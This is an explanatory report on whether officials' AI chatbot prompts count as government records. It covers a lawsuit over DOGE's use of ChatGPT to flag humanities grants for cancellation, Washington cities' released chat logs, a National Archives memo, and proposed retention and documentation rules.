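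The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case is still before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The National Law Review's *Defunding DEI Hits a Legal Wall* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, reached a similar First Amendment conclusion about research grants, though that ruling doesn't bind the Second Circuit. Even if the government wins, the spreadsheet will still show Fox's questions and ChatGPT's answers.

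### What Washington cities' chats contained

The chats from Washington State are more ordinary. Choi (2026) reports in *Public Records Act Meets AI* that journalists at Cascade PBS, a public broadcaster, obtained city officials' ChatGPT logs through records requests. Officials had used the chatbot to draft emails to constituents, mayoral letters, speeches, press releases and policy documents. Some of its wording appeared in messages the cities sent in officials' names.

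Poynter's *Is your mayor using ChatGPT?* reports that the city of Bellingham used ChatGPT to help write its draft AI policy. The investigation opens with a letter from Mayor Kim Lund urging the state to give the Lummi Nation a grant for a crime victims coordinator.

The state's broad law helps explain why the cities released the logs. Schwabe notes that the law covers writings about government business that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained".

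A federal official who did the same work could usually satisfy the National Archives by keeping only the final letter, because the letter is a record and a draft that nobody else sees often isn't. The public loses little when the log behind a press release isn't kept. But the reader of a letter of support may take it as the mayor's own assessment, and only the log would show how much of that assessment came from her.

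Neither the lawsuit nor the city logs can show how often officials' chats contain anything important, because journalists and lawyers naturally highlight the most striking examples.

### Would the memo have preserved the grant prompts?

The National Archives issued its memo 16 months after the terminations, so it didn't apply to them. It might not have covered all of DOGE's files anyway, because DOGE is part of the Executive Office of the President, where the Presidential Records Act may apply instead. But Fox and Cavanaugh also worked for GSA and sent their lists to the endowment, and both of those are ordinary agencies.

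If the memo had applied, the National Archives' test would probably have sorted the material as follows.

| Material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| The termination letters | Federal records, like other official letters |
| The final lists with the "DEI Rationale" | Federal records, because DOGE circulated them and used them to cancel grants |
| The spreadsheet of prompts and answers | A federal record if Fox saved it in an agency system, because he used it for official business |
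| The same prompts, if Fox had left them in a chat window | Not on the memo's list of likely records, but arguably still "appropriate for preservation" |

The situation in the last row could easily have occurred here. Fox probably used a spreadsheet because he had so many grants to check. With only 20, he might have pasted each description into ChatGPT and copied the answers into his list. The endowment would then have had rationales such as "#DEI" without the question that produced them, and would have had no reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote them.

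Even if the uncaptured prompts still counted as records, the endowment's records staff couldn't have preserved them without knowing they existed. The people who knew about the prompts had little reason to volunteer evidence that might embarrass them.

An official who relied on the memo's short description of intermediary records might also have deleted Fox's prompts as soon as the final list was finished, although the full schedule doesn't allow officials to delete evidence of decision-making that soon.

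Fox must have questioned ChatGPT between 13 March 2025, when the endowment sent DOGE its ratings, and 1 April, when McDonald commented on the rationales. If the prompts had existed only in an account that deleted chats after 30 days, nearly all would have been gone before the first lawsuit on 1 May.

Before the chats were deleted, a court might have been able to obtain them. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) argues that a user who can log in and retrieve a chat history probably controls it for purposes of a lawsuit. After the deletion, McMahon would have had to rely on Fox's memory of what he had typed. The exact words mattered to her because she thought asking whether a project related "at all" to DEI led ChatGPT to flag descriptions that merely mentioned history, culture or identity.

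### The criticism of the memo

Ramzanali and Mullins warned that an agency could escape oversight by creating no record of its dealings with AI. The hypothetical version of the humanities case, in which Fox saves nothing, is close to this.

The events support them only in part. Officials did create a good record, but the government left it out of the file it first gave the court, and McMahon found that the government hadn't searched for documents in good faith. A stricter rule on saving prompts wouldn't have fixed that, but it would have ensured that the prompts still existed when she ordered a proper search.

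In April 2026, Jason Baron, a former director of litigation at the National Archives, said the White House's new records rules made recordkeeping there "largely discretionary rather than mandatory", according to Newsmax's *WH Eases Records Rules After DOJ Deems Law Unconstitutional* (2026). The AI memo, which Baron was not discussing, leaves the duty to keep records in place, but an employee who decides alone which of her prompts to save has similar discretion in practice.

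Another complaint, which Marcum (2026) made on social media, is that the public didn't appear to have had an opportunity to comment before the National Archives adopted the guidance. The National Archives mentioned no consultation in its cover note. It probably had no duty to consult the public, because agencies generally don't have to invite comments on guidance that only interprets a law.

The public can comment before the National Archives approves a schedule for destroying records. If an agency uses the memo to classify most of its prompts as non-records, it can delete them without public comment. Public comments on a draft of the memo might have exposed some of its gaps. For example, it doesn't address answers that an official acts on but never saves.

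Marcum summarized the memo as treating prompts as records "only if" agencies maintain them on their own systems. That is stricter than the memo itself, which gives examples of what is likely to be a record. But a busy records officer could easily read the memo as Marcum did, and an agency policy based on that reading would lose more material than the National Archives intended.

### The case for the memo

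The Federal Records Act has never required officials to document everything they think about or look up. An official who works through a problem in her head or talks it over with a colleague leaves no trail. If she uses a chatbot instead, it produces text that wouldn't otherwise exist, but it isn't obvious that the government should keep that text merely because it can.

This argument works well for brainstorming, but less well when AI replaces work that used to leave a paper trail. Proposals to the endowment normally go through panels of outside experts, staff recommendations and an advisory council before the chair decides. Fox's prompt replaced that kind of review when DOGE decided which projects should lose their funding. If he hadn't saved it, the public would have lost documentation it could once expect.

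Keeping everything would also create risks. Prompts may contain an applicant's medical details or an employee's complaint about a supervisor, and a hacker could steal them all from a complete archive. FedScoop's *The Wild West of AI?*, a commentary on managing government data, warns that keeping information "just in case" adds to an agency's long-term liability without proportional value. It recommends setting clear retention periods for prompts and outputs, and destroying them once they serve no legal, operational or mission purpose. Under that rule, an agency would keep a prompt that explains why someone lost a grant for as long as it served one of those purposes.

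Storage is a weaker objection. If a tenth of the 3.4 million people with access to the government's AI tools sent five prompts every working day, they would produce about 425 million exchanges a year. At five kilobytes each, the text would take up only about two terabytes, though uploaded files could add far more.

Finding the important exchanges would cost much more than storing them. FOIA offices are already overwhelmed, and a larger archive would give them more to search and redact. *NARA Says AI Use Doesn’t Automatically Create Federal Records*, by the software vendor Qflow, points out that storage can solve a problem of volume, but people have to decide which exchanges count. The memo still requires those decisions, but leaves them to millions of employees, most of whom have no training in records law and will have to make them in the middle of other work.

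Officials might also stop using approved tools if they knew the agency kept everything they typed. Some might move to personal accounts, which their agency couldn't see, and others might stop asking the basic questions that prevent mistakes. There doesn't seem to be good evidence on how common this would be, but lawyers already recommend some caution. Choi tells California agencies to prepare for public scrutiny of their chats and to limit the use of AI for sensitive or high-profile communications.

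A complete archive could also help an agency monitor its own staff. American Oversight (2025) requested records about reports that DOGE was using AI to monitor government employees' communications. An employee who had read those reports might reasonably hesitate to ask an official chatbot how to report misconduct.

The best reply to Ramzanali and Mullins is that the law already covers the conversations they care about most. An official who bases an important decision on a chatbot's answer can't lawfully discard the exchange just because she never saved it.

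That reply is right about the law, but it depends heavily on the official, who has to recognize that she relied on the answer and then save evidence that may make her look careless or biased. If she doesn't, probably nobody else will find out.

### Keeping every chat for a fixed period

An agency could keep all chats in its official accounts for a fixed period, then delete them automatically unless someone had moved them to a permanent file. The Army already captures everything on its AI systems, though without a fixed retention period.

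A retention period of 30 days would have been too short for the humanities case. With 180 days, the usual limit for short-lived records, the earliest prompts would have survived until September 2025, four months after the lawsuits began and the government had to start preserving evidence. A year or two would be safer for decisions about benefits, since an applicant may take months to learn why an agency rejected her.

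This remedy would have drawbacks. For as long as the chats existed, requesters could seek them under FOIA, and staff would have to search them. The fear of surveillance would also be justified if managers could browse the archive freely. The agency could reduce that risk by requiring a records officer or inspector general to approve any search of another person's chats.

A fixed period also wouldn't capture chats in personal accounts. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* tells state employees that AI interactions for their jobs are public records even in a personal account, and reminds them that state policy forbids using such accounts for work. A federal agency could adopt an equally clear rule, but it would still depend on employees to hand over the chats.

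### Recording how officials used AI

Agencies could instead require any decision document that AI helped to produce to include a short note stating which tool officials used, what they asked and how they used the answer. The note would take a few minutes to write. If the DOGE lists had included one, McDonald would have known where the rationales came from. That might not have saved any grants, since DOGE rejected his recommendation anyway.

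A note can't replace the exchange, because its author chooses what to include. "AI-assisted review for DEI content" would have fairly described Fox's work but left out the words "at all". The White House's new rules encouraged staff to write summaries instead of preserving original messages, which Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called "a great way to rewrite history", according to Newsmax. A note is more useful if it includes the location of the saved conversation.

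For some tasks, agencies could require employees to save their prompts. *AI Meets FOIA Law* (2026) proposes that any AI system that searches for documents in response to a FOIA request should record its method, scope, search terms and the records systems it searched. The same requirement would suit any work in which AI sorts people, grants or applications.

It would also take little effort. Fox used one standard prompt for every grant, so an agency would have to keep only that prompt, the list of descriptions and the answers. Of these remedies, this one probably does the most for the effort it takes, because it covers a small share of all chats but many of those that affect large numbers of people. It wouldn't catch a single conversation that changes a director's mind about a policy, so an agency would still need another safeguard for such conversations.

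In *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*, Godbout wants the National Archives to introduce standards for retaining AI models and to clarify its rules on generative tools. Godbout runs an AI consultancy and was once chief technology officer of the Environmental Protection Agency. Keeping the model makes sense for a system that an agency built, but an agency that subscribes to ChatGPT doesn't have the model. Fox's prompt might get different answers from the current version of ChatGPT, so the agency should save the original answers, along with the model's name and version.

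None of these measures will work if nobody checks whether employees follow them. A records officer could sample recent chats from offices that make major decisions and see whether the important ones were saved in the official files, but only if agencies keep chats for a fixed period.

Outsiders could also do some checking, without reading private conversations, if every agency published what controls it has for logging and auditing its staff's use of chatbots. Raskin and Garcia asked the White House about its controls in their October 2026 letter about Trump's reported use of Grok, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*.
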